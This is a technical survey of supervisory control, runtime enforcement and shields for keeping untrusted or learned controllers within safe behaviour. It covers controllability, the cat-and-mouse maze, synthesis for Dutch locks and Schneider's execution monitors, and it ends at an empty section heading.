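# Supervisory control and runtime enforcement as ancestors of shields for learned controllers

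## Keeping an untrusted controller within safe behaviour: the problem and its vocabulary

Supervisory control, runtime enforcement and shielding all keep a running system within bounds by adding a component that restricts what it does. Control theorists developed supervisory control in the 1980s for factories and communication networks. Runtime enforcement comes from computer security, where the restricted system is a program that its user has no particular reason to trust. Shields appeared in hardware design in 2015, and by 2017 researchers were applying them to controllers that learn by trial and error. Control engineering also has a related tradition in which a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one. The added component may be called a supervisor, monitor, shield or safety filter, and *enforcer* is a convenient word for all of them.

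The problem common to all of them is that a component may be useful even though nobody can prove that it will never do harm. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. From outside, the controller is simple, with one input that signals an approaching emergency vehicle and two outputs that set the lights. Internally, it may have to coordinate with other crossings, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the time of day and the weather, which can make the design too complex for formal verification. The critical requirements are still short: the two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for an interval before green passes from one road to the other. A small circuit attached to the controller's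 output can enforce these requirements regardless of how the controller works internally.

Testing cannot show that a controller fails rarely enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no test programme flies for a billion hours. In the alternative it describes, a primary controller built for performance proposes an action. An enforcer then uses the proposal and the current state of the system to choose a safe action as close to the proposal as possible. Engineers need to prove only that the enforcer works. The proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complicated, and they don't have to repeat it each time they update that controller.

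The primary controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues open with this case, but warn that although an enforcer adds to confidence in a system, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

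### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The obvious enforcer blocks a proposed action only if its immediate result breaks a rule, so it can intervene too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff. Suppose the rule is never to cross the edge, and the car needs 45 metres to stop at its present speed. Hard braking can still stop it in time from 50 metres away, but from 40 metres nothing can, even though the car won't break the rule for another second or so. The enforcer approves every step until the one that would take the car over the edge, and by then it has no safe action to substitute.

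Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule at the moment, from a safe set, the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside any safe set because it cannot avoid the crash. The enforcer must identify the permitted states from which a violation is unavoidable and keep the system from entering them.

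The enforcer needs a model of how the system moves and what its controls can achieve, because the rule alone doesn't determine which states are lost. Better brakes, for example, shrink the region of lost states, and an icy road enlarges it. If the surroundings can also act, the model must cover what they might do. Shields handle this by treating the surroundings as the opponent in a two-player safety game, which the system wins by staying in safe states whatever the opponent does.

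### Events, languages and automata

The car moves continuously, but for many systems it is enough to record what happens and in which order. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built supervisory control on such records. An *event* is an abrupt, named change, such as the arrival of a part, the loss of a data packet or the breakdown of a machine. A *string* is a finite sequence of events, and a *language* is a set of strings. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) uses a language to describe everything a system can do, and leaves out clock times because many questions depend only on order.

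Their simplest worked example is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. An idle machine can start a job. A working machine can finish the job and return to idle, or it can break down. A broken machine can be repaired, which also returns it to idle. If ε stands for the empty string, in which nothing has happened yet, the whole language fits on one line:

(start finish + start breakdown repair)* (ε + start + start breakdown)

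The plus sign means "or" and the star means "any number of times, including none". The expression describes a machine that goes through any number of complete cycles, each ending in a finished job or a repair, and is then at rest, in the middle of a job, or waiting for the mechanic. Because the number of cycles has no limit, the machine can generate infinitely many strings with only three states.

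This language is *prefix closed*, meaning it contains every beginning of every string in it. A machine that has started and finished must earlier have started without finishing, so a language that contains "start finish" must also contain "start" and the empty string.

The diagram of states and arrows behind the example is an *automaton*. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the next state for a state and an event. The function is partial because some events cannot occur in some states. For example, an idle machine cannot finish. The language of the automaton is the set of strings that can be traced along the arrows from the initial state. Some languages need infinitely many states. Ramadge and Wonham mention a buffer from which machines never take more parts than they have put in. If the buffer has no size limit, its automaton needs a different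 state for each possible number of parts.

Automata also show why large systems are hard to verify. Two independent three-state machines have nine joint states, and ten have 59,049. Ramadge and Wonham stress this exponential growth.

A rule is also a language: the set of strings that someone permits. Suppose a factory owner permits only strings without a breakdown. A breakdown is an uncontrollable event, meaning the supervisor cannot prevent it, and it can follow any start. The supervisor can therefore guarantee the rule only by never letting the machine start. "Working" is then a lost state, as 40 metres from the cliff was, and the owner would do better to choose a different rule.

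### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

The two basic kinds of rule are *safety* properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes these definitions precise by representing a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If the program stops, its final state is repeated forever.

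P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into an execution in P. Mutual exclusion is an example: two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time, where a critical section is code that only one process may run at a time. Once both have been there together, nothing that follows can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in P. An example is guaranteed service, which requires that every request eventually receives an answer. However long a request has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite record can prove a violation.

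A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a shared resource's availability. "No user waits for ever" is not a safety property, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is, because a violation can be detected as soon as the maximum has passed. In practice, many requirements that sound like liveness have an underlying deadline of this sort.

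Alpern and Schneider's definition is not enough to identify the lost states, because it allows any continuation that satisfies the property, even a physically impossible one. The car two feet from the wall has not yet violated the property, since the definition allows a continuation in which it stops instantly. The enforcer therefore needs a model of the car to determine when a crash, as defined by the safety property, has become unavoidable.

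Engineers often write such properties in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, the version that Alshiekh and colleagues use, X means "at the next step", G "at every step from now on", F "at some step, now or later", and U "until". Their running example is a hot-water tank with an inflow valve. To spare the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds, with one step to the second. Half of that rule reads:

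G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

One formula requires that, at every step, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Another applies the same rule to opening, and two more, G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. The specification is a safety property, and a known procedure translates it into an automaton in which every forbidden step leads to an error state.

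The tank example shows how a shield plans ahead. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and the outflow can drop to nothing. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, so opening it may add 6 litres before it can be closed. From a level of 94 litres that makes 100, which the specification forbids. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute therefore blocks the valve from opening at any level above 93. This threshold follows from the rules and the known limits on the flow of water, although no formula in the specification contains it.

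### Controllers that learn

The tank has a heater whose energy use depends on the water level, but nobody has written down how. This problem suits *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent's environment is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a number, the *reward*, for each transition. At each step, the agent observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

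An agent that learns only from rewards has to take a disastrous action, perhaps more than once, to learn that it is disastrous. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore define safe reinforcement learning as requiring the agent to satisfy the safety specification during learning as well as afterwards. The enforcer can work with much less information than the agent has to learn. To keep the tank from overflowing, it needs bounds on the water flow and the rule about the valve, but not the heater's energy consumption.

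### Where the distrust lies

The traditions differ in which component they treat as unreliable. In supervisory control, it is the *plant*, the control engineer's word for the thing under control. The plant produces events on its own, some of them unwelcome, and the supervisor can prevent only some events. Designers do not assume that the plant is hostile or badly made, and they trust their model of it completely. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) traces the field's history from 1980.

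Backup controllers address the reverse case, in which the aircraft or chemical process is fairly well understood and the doubt is about the sophisticated software that steers it. An early document is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, a report by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Lui Sha's paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" followed in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

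The idea is now also applied to neural networks, which often perform well but are hard to verify before use, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The older remedy of running several copies of a component does not help much here, because learned components are prone to design faults, which the copies can share (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). A backup that works on different principles is less likely to fail at the same time.

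In runtime enforcement, the untrusted component is a program, which may well be malicious. Schneider's 2000 paper gave the field its theory. His monitor watches the program's steps and stops it just before it breaks a policy, for instance when it tries to send a message after reading a file. The monitor has no model of what the program might do next. The program may also tamper with the monitor, a risk that hardly arises in a factory, so Schneider requires the two to be isolated from each other.

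The shields that Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 guard against faults in a hardware design, including faults in third-party components whose source code the buyer never sees. Bloem and colleagues are less distrustful than Schneider, since they assume in good faith that the design is correct and want certainty only on a few critical points. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to a learning agent instead of a hardware design. Such a shield can overrule the agent's choices, but it can only anticipate what the environment will do.

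## Supervisory control: disabling events so that a plant stays within a safe language

Around 1980, engineers could describe factories, traffic systems and databases as sequences of events but had no general method for computing a controller from such a description. They simulated the system, analysed its queues, or wrote the control logic by hand and revised it until it passed their checks. Wonham and colleagues recall that the literature often did not clearly distinguish the controller from the plant. In *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1982) gave a two-page outline of a theory that starts from this distinction. A full account, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, followed in 1987.

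The theory first models the plant alone, as a language L that contains everything the plant could do without interference. A second language describes what the designer permits, and the designer computes the supervisor from the two. In their 1989 survey, Ramadge and Wonham separate the plant from the supervisor to distinguish the behaviour that the designer wants from the limits that the equipment imposes. They admit that this split can look artificial in a computer system, where both may belong to one program.

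The supervisor can only disable events, so it never starts a machine or sends a packet. Ramadge and Wonham called it a "supervisor" because control engineers usually took "controller" to mean something that forces events to happen. Some tasks do require forcing an event, such as closing a valve before a deadline. A timed version of the theory from 1994 handles these tasks by treating each clock tick as an event and letting the supervisor make certain "forcible" events happen before the next tick.

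A supervisor that disables every event it can will often satisfy the specification, because an inactive plant violates few requirements. Ramadge and Wonham therefore also require the supervisor to be maximally permissive, meaning that it disables only what it must for the specification to hold. Much of the mathematics concerns whether such a supervisor exists and how to find it.

### The supervisor and the closed loop

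Let Σ be the set of all events in the plant. The designer divides it into the controllable events Σc, which the hardware can prevent, such as starting a job, and the uncontrollable events Σu, which it cannot, such as a breakdown or a lost packet. If the designer lists an event as controllable but the hardware cannot prevent it, the guarantees that follow no longer hold.

At every moment the supervisor applies a *control input*, the set of events it allows next. Every control input must include all of Σu. The supervisor is a function f that assigns a control input f(w) to each string w that the plant can generate, so its choice can depend on the whole past. In the basic theory, it observes every event.

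The plant and the supervisor together form a closed loop. Its language, written L_f, follows from two rules:

1. The empty string ε is in L_f.
2. If w is in L_f, then wσ is in L_f exactly when the plant can produce the event σ after w and f(w) contains σ.

A supervisor cannot store a separate decision for each of infinitely many strings, so in practice it is an automaton that changes state as events occur in the plant, with a table that lists the events enabled in each state.

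### Which languages a supervisor can achieve

Suppose the designer wants the closed loop to generate exactly K, a nonempty part of L. Ramadge and Wonham call K *controllable* if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The bar means prefix closure, so K̄ contains every string in K and all their prefixes. K̄Σu contains the strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a string in K̄. The intersection with L keeps only those that the plant can generate. The condition therefore requires that no uncontrollable event can take the plant from inside K̄ to outside it.

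In a factory example from the 1989 survey, two machines put finished parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The supervisor can prevent a machine from starting a job but not from finishing one. Let K be the set of all strings in which the buffer has not overflowed. Some strings in K end with the buffer full and a feeder machine still at work. The supervisor cannot stop that machine from finishing, and the resulting string is in L but outside K. K is therefore not controllable, even though all its strings are safe.

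The first main theorem states that a supervisor with L_f = K exists if and only if K is prefix closed and controllable. K must be prefix closed for the same reason that L is.

Controllability is necessary for a supervisor to achieve K. Suppose a supervisor achieves K, w is in K, and the plant can produce an uncontrollable event σ after w. The supervisor cannot disable σ, so wσ can occur in the closed loop. Since the closed loop generates exactly K, wσ must be in K.

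The condition is also sufficient. Given a prefix-closed, controllable K, let f be the supervisor that, after each string w in K, enables all uncontrollable events and those controllable events σ for which wσ is in K. Then L_f = K by induction on string length. Both languages contain the empty string. For the inductive step, a controllable event is enabled exactly when it keeps the string in K, and controllability ensures that any uncontrollable event the plant can produce also keeps the string in K.

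### Completed tasks and blocking

A supervisor could obey the first theorem and still bring the plant to a standstill halfway through a job. To rule this out, the designer marks the plant states that count as the completion of a task. In the machine with the states idle, working and down, the natural choice is idle. The *marked language* L_m contains the strings that end in a marked state:

L_m = (start finish + start breakdown repair)*

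The plant is nonblocking if every string in L is the beginning of some string in L_m, so it can always go on to complete a task. A supervised plant must meet the same requirement using only the strings the supervisor allows.

In the second theorem K is a nonempty set of completed tasks, taken from L_m. A supervisor exists that achieves exactly these tasks and keeps the closed loop nonblocking if and only if K is controllable and

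K̄ ∩ L_m = K

This equation means that if the plant completes a task on the way to a longer one in K, the shorter task must also belong to K. For example, K cannot contain "start finish start finish" without "start finish", because the machine has to pass through idle after the first job and the supervisor cannot stop idle from counting as completion.

Nonblocking is weaker than liveness because it guarantees that the plant can still complete a task, but not that it ever will. Ramadge and Wonham make this limit explicit in a version of the theory for infinite sequences of events. Let B be the set of infinite sequences that the plant can generate, and B′ the part that the designer wants. A nonblocking supervisor can achieve B′ only if the prefixes of B′ form a controllable language and B′ contains every sequence in B whose prefixes are all prefixes of sequences in B′. The supervisor observes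 only finite strings, so it cannot exclude an infinite sequence whose finite prefixes are all acceptable. If the plant can postpone a task forever without doing anything forbidden, selectively disabling events will not make it finish.

### The largest controllable sublanguage

When the permitted language is not controllable, the supervisor has to enforce a smaller language that is. There may be many of these, and it is not obvious that one is best, since two might each permit something valuable that the other forbids.

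Ramadge and Wonham showed that a designer can allow both of two controllable languages, K₁ and K₂, because their union is also controllable. Take any string w in the prefix closure of the union. Then w is a prefix of a string in at least one of the languages, say K₁. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event σ after w, then wσ is in the prefix closure K̄₁ because K₁ is controllable. It is therefore also in the prefix closure of the union, as controllability requires. The same argument works for infinitely many languages.

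The union of all the controllable languages inside K is therefore controllable. It is the largest controllable language inside K because it contains all the others. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage, written K↑, and a supervisor that achieves it is maximally permissive. Unions also preserve the equation for marked languages, so a largest solution exists for nonblocking supervision too.

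K↑ may be empty, in which case no supervisor can meet the specification and the designer has to change the rules or the plant. Ramadge and Wonham also warn that a largest solution may not exist in extensions of the model with communication delays or simultaneous events.

To compute K↑, start with K₀ = K and repeat

K_{j+1} = K ∩ T_j

where T_j is the largest prefix-closed language with T_jΣu ∩ L ⊆ K̄_j. In words, T_j contains the strings along which no single uncontrollable event could, at any point, have taken the plant outside K̄_j. Each pass removes the strings that are one uncontrollable event away from trouble. A removed string then counts as trouble itself, so the next pass may remove strings that lead to it. The iteration stops when a pass removes nothing, at a *fixpoint* of the operation.

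In the factory, the first pass removes strings in which the buffer is full while a feeder machine is working. The second removes strings in which one slot is free while both feeders are working, since one may finish and fill the slot, leaving the other with nowhere to put its part. The removal stops there because this situation arises when a job starts, and the supervisor can disable that event. Under the resulting rule, which was not in the original specification, a job can start only if the buffer has a free slot for it and for every job already in progress.

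If automata with m and n states describe the plant and the specification, the iteration ends after at most mn passes, and the whole computation takes time of the order of m²n². A programmer can carry it out on the combined automaton, whose states pair a plant state with a specification state:

1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
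3. Delete every state from which no remaining path leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything.

The deletions must be repeated because an uncontrollable event may lead to a state that was deleted for blocking. Ramadge and Wonham mention that worst-case dynamic programming, which is also used for games, can solve some of the same problems, but they find that it reveals little of the algebra.

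### A cat and a mouse in five rooms

The best-known example in the 1989 survey puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each doorway admits only one of the animals and, with one exception, only in one direction. The cat can walk round two loops that meet in room 0:

0 → 1 → 2 → 0 and 0 → 3 → 4 → 0

The mouse has its own doors and goes round the same loops in the opposite direction:

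0 → 2 → 1 → 0 and 0 → 4 → 3 → 0

The cat has one more door, c7, which connects rooms 1 and 3 in both directions. The supervisor can open and close every door except c7, which always stays open. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms, and within those limits they should have as much freedom as possible.

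In state (2,4), the cat is in room 2 and the mouse is in room 4. Each animal has five possible positions, which makes 25 joint states. The animals are together in five of these and apart in the other 20. In two of those 20, (1,3) and (3,1), the cat can enter the mouse's room through c7, a door that nobody can close. Deleting these two leaves 18.

The next step is to delete the states with no way back to (2,4). One of them is (0,3). The cat can leave room 0 for room 3, where the mouse is, or for room 1, which produces the deleted state (1,3). The mouse can leave room 3 only for room 0, where the cat is. Every move is forbidden, so both animals are stuck. Eight other states lead only to dead ends or round in circles among themselves, and nine states remain:

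(2,4), (0,4), (1,4), (3,4), (2,3), (2,0), (2,1), (1,0), (3,0)

The check on c7 now has to be repeated. It removes no states, because c7 connects (1,4) with (3,4) and (1,0) with (3,0), and all four are still in the list, so the algorithm stops. The animals cannot reach the last three states in the list from (2,4) through permitted states, so the closed loop uses six states. Both animals are at home in one of these, only the cat is out in three, and only the mouse is out in two.

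The rules for the doors follow from this list. The cat's door from room 3 to room 4 and the mouse's door from room 0 to room 2 are always closed, since each leads into the other animal's home. The doors by which the animals leave home are open only when both are home, so as soon as one leaves, the supervisor closes the other's exit until the first returns.

This agrees with Ramadge and Wonham's published supervisor, which has only two states. In one, both animals are at home and either may leave. In the other, one animal is out and the other is confined. The supervisor doesn't need to track which animal is out, because closing the exit of an animal that has already left makes no difference.

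Reducing six states to two is easy here, but *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding a supervisor with the fewest possible states is computationally intractable in general, even though finding some correct supervisor for a fully observed plant is easy. Ramadge and Wonham think a clear structure usually matters more than having the fewest states.

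The maze also shows that nonblocking does not guarantee liveness. Once the cat has left home, it can walk back and forth through c7 for ever, and the mouse then stays locked in room 4. The supervisor still meets the specification, which requires only that the way home stay open.

### Geometric origins and a cold reception

The idea of looking for a largest controllable object came from an older branch of control theory. Wonham's 1974 book (listed in his *Publications*) covers the geometric approach to linear control, in which the behaviour of a system corresponds to subspaces of a vector space. Some of these subspaces are *controlled invariant*, meaning that feedback can keep the system inside them once it is there. Any given subspace of permitted states contains a largest controlled invariant subspace. Wonham and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on this theory, using feedback to obtain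 languages instead of subspaces.

The theory connected computer science and control engineering, but neither field welcomed it. Computer scientists considered its use of finite automata trivial or old, and control engineers considered automata impractical or irrelevant. An anonymous reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to consider the paper eventually accepted it as a supposed contribution to optimal control, and it appeared in 1987.

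The computer scientists had some reason to say that the idea was not entirely new. In 1980 André Arnold and Maurice Nivat published work on controlling the behaviour of systems, and Wonham and colleagues now acknowledge that this work anticipated parts of the theory. The two groups learned of each other's work only in 1992.

### State explosion

The control engineers' doubts about practicality were better founded. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of components. For a workcell with ten machines of five states each, Wonham and colleagues count 5¹⁰ states, or about ten million, before adding a specification. A program that lists every state and transition soon runs out of memory.

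One reply is *modular* supervision, which gives each requirement its own supervisor and allows an event only if all the supervisors allow it. The factory with the buffer has four requirements. The buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not take a part from an empty buffer, the two feeders must be repaired in the order they broke down, and repair of the third machine takes priority over both. For a small buffer, a single supervisor for all four has 96 states and 302 transitions, which Ramadge and Wonham found too large to draw. The modular solution controls the factory in exactly the same way with a few small automata. One counts the free slots minus the feeders at work and disables new starts when the count reaches zero, which is the rule the iteration produced. Another counts the parts in the buffer and stops the third machine from taking one when the buffer is empty.

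Supervisors that work separately may not work together. For example, if a vehicle can return to its depot by either of two roads, and one supervisor closes the first road while another closes the second, the vehicle cannot return, even though each supervisor alone would leave it a route. Ramadge and Wonham call two languages *nonconflicting* if every string that is a prefix of both can be extended to a string that belongs to both. When this holds for the tasks that the separate supervisors allow, their combination is nonblocking. But checking this may require analyzing the whole system, which again takes an exponential amount of computation.

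*Hierarchical* supervision puts a manager above the plant. The manager uses a smaller model that contains only the significant events, and lower levels carry out its decisions. The smaller model may omit something that affects what the lower level can do, in which case the plant is more restricted than the model predicts. Adding the missing detail fixes this, but Wonham and colleagues note that the improved model can become larger than the one it was meant to simplify.

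Other researchers kept the large state space and changed how the computer stores it. *Symbolic* methods replace a list of states with a formula or diagram that the program can use to check whether a state is in the set. Wonham and colleagues compare this to writing the number 123 in three digits instead of making 123 marks. Binary decision diagrams, which represent sets compactly as chains of yes-or-no tests, are a common choice. Engineers can also add variables to automata, so that one state and a counter replace many states.

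The structure of some problems avoids the explosion altogether. Suppose p machines run independently and at most k of them may be in a certain condition at once. Ramadge and Wonham report that a program can compute a maximally permissive supervisor in time polynomial in both p and the size of each machine, because it can analyse the machines separately. But if the machines have even one event in common, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem.

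### Industrial use

As late as 2018, Wonham and colleagues wrote that realistic industrial applications were "as yet few in number". They blamed engineers' lack of experience with automata and, more seriously, a lack of industrial-quality software. Many proposed applications had never run on actual hardware in a commercial setting. The exceptions they list begin with an assembly testbed in Grenoble in 1994 and include a telephone directory call centre. The largest for which they give a size is a magnetic resonance scanner's patient support system, with over six billion states.

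The most extensive programme since then is in the Netherlands, where Rijkswaterstaat, the national infrastructure agency, has to renovate or replace many bridges, locks and tunnels. These structures suit the theory well because commands to motors and signals are controllable and sensor readings are uncontrollable. For example, a supervisor can disable the command to raise a bridge until the barriers are down. Goorden, Moormann and colleagues review the work, which Rijkswaterstaat funded, in *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*.

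Goorden and colleagues' main example is Lock III, a fairly small lock with one chamber at Tilburg. Its gates, traffic lights, sensors and 25 operator buttons give an uncontrolled plant with 6.0 × 10³² states, and engineers wrote 142 requirements for it. Goorden and colleagues compared several ways of computing supervisors. *Multilevel synthesis* groups the components that share requirements, computes a supervisor for each group, and then does the same for groups of groups. They also split requirements into smaller ones. For instance, a rule with three conditions about when a gate must not open became 13 rules that each connect fewer components. The stop and emergency-stop buttons needed special treatment because they share requirements with almost every other component and would otherwise produce one very large supervisor at the top.

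| Method for Lock III | States in the supervisors |
|---|---|
| One supervisor for the whole lock | about 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Multilevel synthesis | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Multilevel, requirements split into 358 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Multilevel, components split from 35 into 51 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Multilevel, both splits | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Multilevel, both splits, stop buttons treated separately | 7.7 × 10⁸ |

The last method needs several quadrillion times fewer states than the single supervisor. These figures measure the size of the computation and don't show whether the lock has fewer accidents or breakdowns than one with hand-written software. The separate supervisors may block one another, so Goorden and colleagues describe a test based on the dependencies between components. For Lock III, the test clears 27 of the 51 components in advance, leaving a smaller system to check. *Supervisory control synthesis for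 multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) continues the research on buses, the engineering term for components such as the stop buttons.

The project also showed that no algorithm can make up for mistakes in the requirements. Goorden and colleagues arranged the components of Lock III in a grid that marked which pairs shared a requirement. Four similar stop buttons should have had similar rows, but one row looked different because engineers had made a copying mistake and written "stop4" instead of "stop3" in several requirements. A supervisor computed from those requirements would have satisfied all of them and still been wrong. Sometimes a modelling error is more obvious because the computed supervisor prevents the plant from doing anything. For such cases, Goorden and colleagues describe a method that gives the engineer a reason for each state the algorithm removed.

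Other Dutch projects have tested the method on larger or less reliable equipment. *Modeling for supervisor synthesis* describes a supervisor for the Algera complex, a lock combined with a movable bridge. The supervisor controls 80 actuators using 96 sensors and 63 operator commands. Another supervisor for the bridge keeps it working when one of a pair of stop signs fails, because the engineers included the fault in the plant model. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* (2021) reports that a supervisor for a movable bridge was synthesized, implemented and tested. *Design of a Tunnel Supervisory Controller using Synthesis-Based Engineering* (Moormann, Maessen and colleagues, 2020) applies the approach to the system that coordinates a road tunnel's lighting, ventilation and emergency sensors.

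The theory began in manufacturing and is still applied there. *Identification of Minimally Restrictive Assembly Sequences using Supervisory Control Theory* (2025) uses the software tool Supremica to apply it to the order in which parts are assembled. Maximal permissiveness is directly useful here because the supervisor leaves open every assembly sequence that the constraints allow.

IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (March 2025) reported that, after successful pilots, Rijkswaterstaat was ready to make the method standard for renovating movable bridges and locks. The agency will use it to work out the control requirements before inviting bids, and contractors will still supply the control software. Its programme manager said that simulations save time later by showing operators early how a bridge or lock would behave, and that he expected lower costs. IO+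 gives no measurements of the time or cost savings.

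## Runtime enforcement: stopping or editing what an untrusted program does

Someone who installs a stranger's program rarely has a model of it, so runtime enforcement has no equivalent of the plant automaton in supervisory control. The enforcer observes the program's actions one at a time, and the theory characterizes which policies it can guarantee this way. Schneider did this in 2000 for monitors that can only watch a program, the *target*, and halt it. He called them *execution monitors*. Firewalls and operating system access checks are execution monitors, but compilers and theorem provers are not, because they analyze the program's text to draw conclusions about all its possible executions.

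Runtime enforcement requires some modelling even when it treats the program as a black box. A rule against sending messages after reading a file depends on a complete list of the actions that count as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that finding them can require a detailed understanding of the program.

### Security automata

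Schneider expresses a policy as a *security automaton*, whose input symbols represent the target's steps. The rule about messages needs two states. In the initial state, the program has not yet read a file and may take any step. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has a transition for every step except sending a message, so that step is prohibited.

To enforce the policy, a monitor runs the automaton alongside the target. Each step the target is about to take produces an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for the symbol, the target takes the step and the automaton changes state. Otherwise the monitor terminates the target. This is called *truncation* because it cuts the target's execution short without otherwise changing it.

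A security automaton can have infinitely many states, so it can express more than simple prohibitions. In Schneider's access-control example, the state is a table of users, objects and rights. The automaton allows an operation if the table contains the necessary right, and operations that grant or revoke rights change the table.

Monitors of this kind are easy to combine. Several running together enforce all their policies, because any one of them can halt the target. Modular supervisors can block one another, as in the example of the vehicle with two closed roads, but this counts as a failure only because the plant must be able to complete its task. Schneider's theory has no such requirement, so halting the program counts as a success.

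### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider's main result is that an execution monitor can enforce only policies that are safety properties. This follows from what the monitor can observe.

The monitor observes a single execution, so the policy must classify each execution on its own. This excludes *information flow* policies, which restrict what an observer can infer about secret data. Suppose a program prints a number. Whether the number reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed with a different secret, and the actual execution does not contain that information. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as banning all messages after a file is read, but this also stops harmless messages.

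The monitor also has no information about the future. If an execution so far violates the policy, the monitor cannot let it continue, even if later steps could correct the violation, because the program might stop before reaching them. Every beginning of an acceptable execution must therefore be acceptable too. A monitor that rejects an execution must also do so after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property.

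The converse is false, because the monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. The earlier example of a maximum waiting time is one of them if the limit is in seconds, because terminating the program does not end the user's wait. If the limit is in execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the count runs out.

### The limits of computation

Schneider's conditions do not guarantee that a computer can carry out the monitor's check. Mahesh Viswanathan added in 2000 that a program must be able to decide whether each finite execution is acceptable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, shows why this matters by considering a monitor that can read the target's program text and so predict its next step. With unlimited computing power, an imaginary monitor of this kind could enforce "every program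 must eventually halt" by determining at the outset whether the program halts and rejecting it if it doesn't. No real monitor can do this, because no algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs.

The extra condition leaves only policies whose violations a computer can always find in finite time. A search can simulate the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. It eventually finds an execution that violates the policy if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever. Computability theorists call such policies *co-recursively enumerable*.

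This class is larger than the class of policies that a checker can settle before the program runs. A checker can settle "the program terminates within 100 steps" because it needs to try only finitely many inputs for 100 steps each. No checker can settle "the program never writes to the boot sector of the disk" for every program, because doing so would solve the halting problem. A monitor avoids this problem by waiting until the program is about to write there.

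Hamlen and colleagues then show that even this class includes policies that monitors cannot enforce, because a monitor has to respond to a violation and the response may itself break the policy. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that they must never terminate.

The response may also come too late. In one of their examples, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program announces when it has finished, and the service may then lend the resource to another program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after this announcement. A monitor can detect a forbidden use when it is about to happen, but by then a second program may have the resource, and nobody can take it back from either. To act in time, the monitor would have to suppress the announcement whenever the program might use the resource again, and determining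 whether it might is as hard as the halting problem.

Hamlen and colleagues define more accurately which policies a monitor can enforce by comparing monitors with *program rewriters*, which alter a program before it runs. A rewriter can insert the monitor's checks directly into the code, as Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson had done in prototypes for Intel machine code and the Java virtual machine. Hamlen and colleagues argue that the policies a monitor can really enforce are those that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by a rewriter.

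Rewriting can also enforce some policies that monitoring cannot. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which in general cannot be done in finite time. A rewriter can change the directory-listing operation to leave the file out. It does not have to determine whether the program would have reacted to the file, because programs that would have ignored it behave as before and the others can no longer react to it.

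### Soundness and transparency

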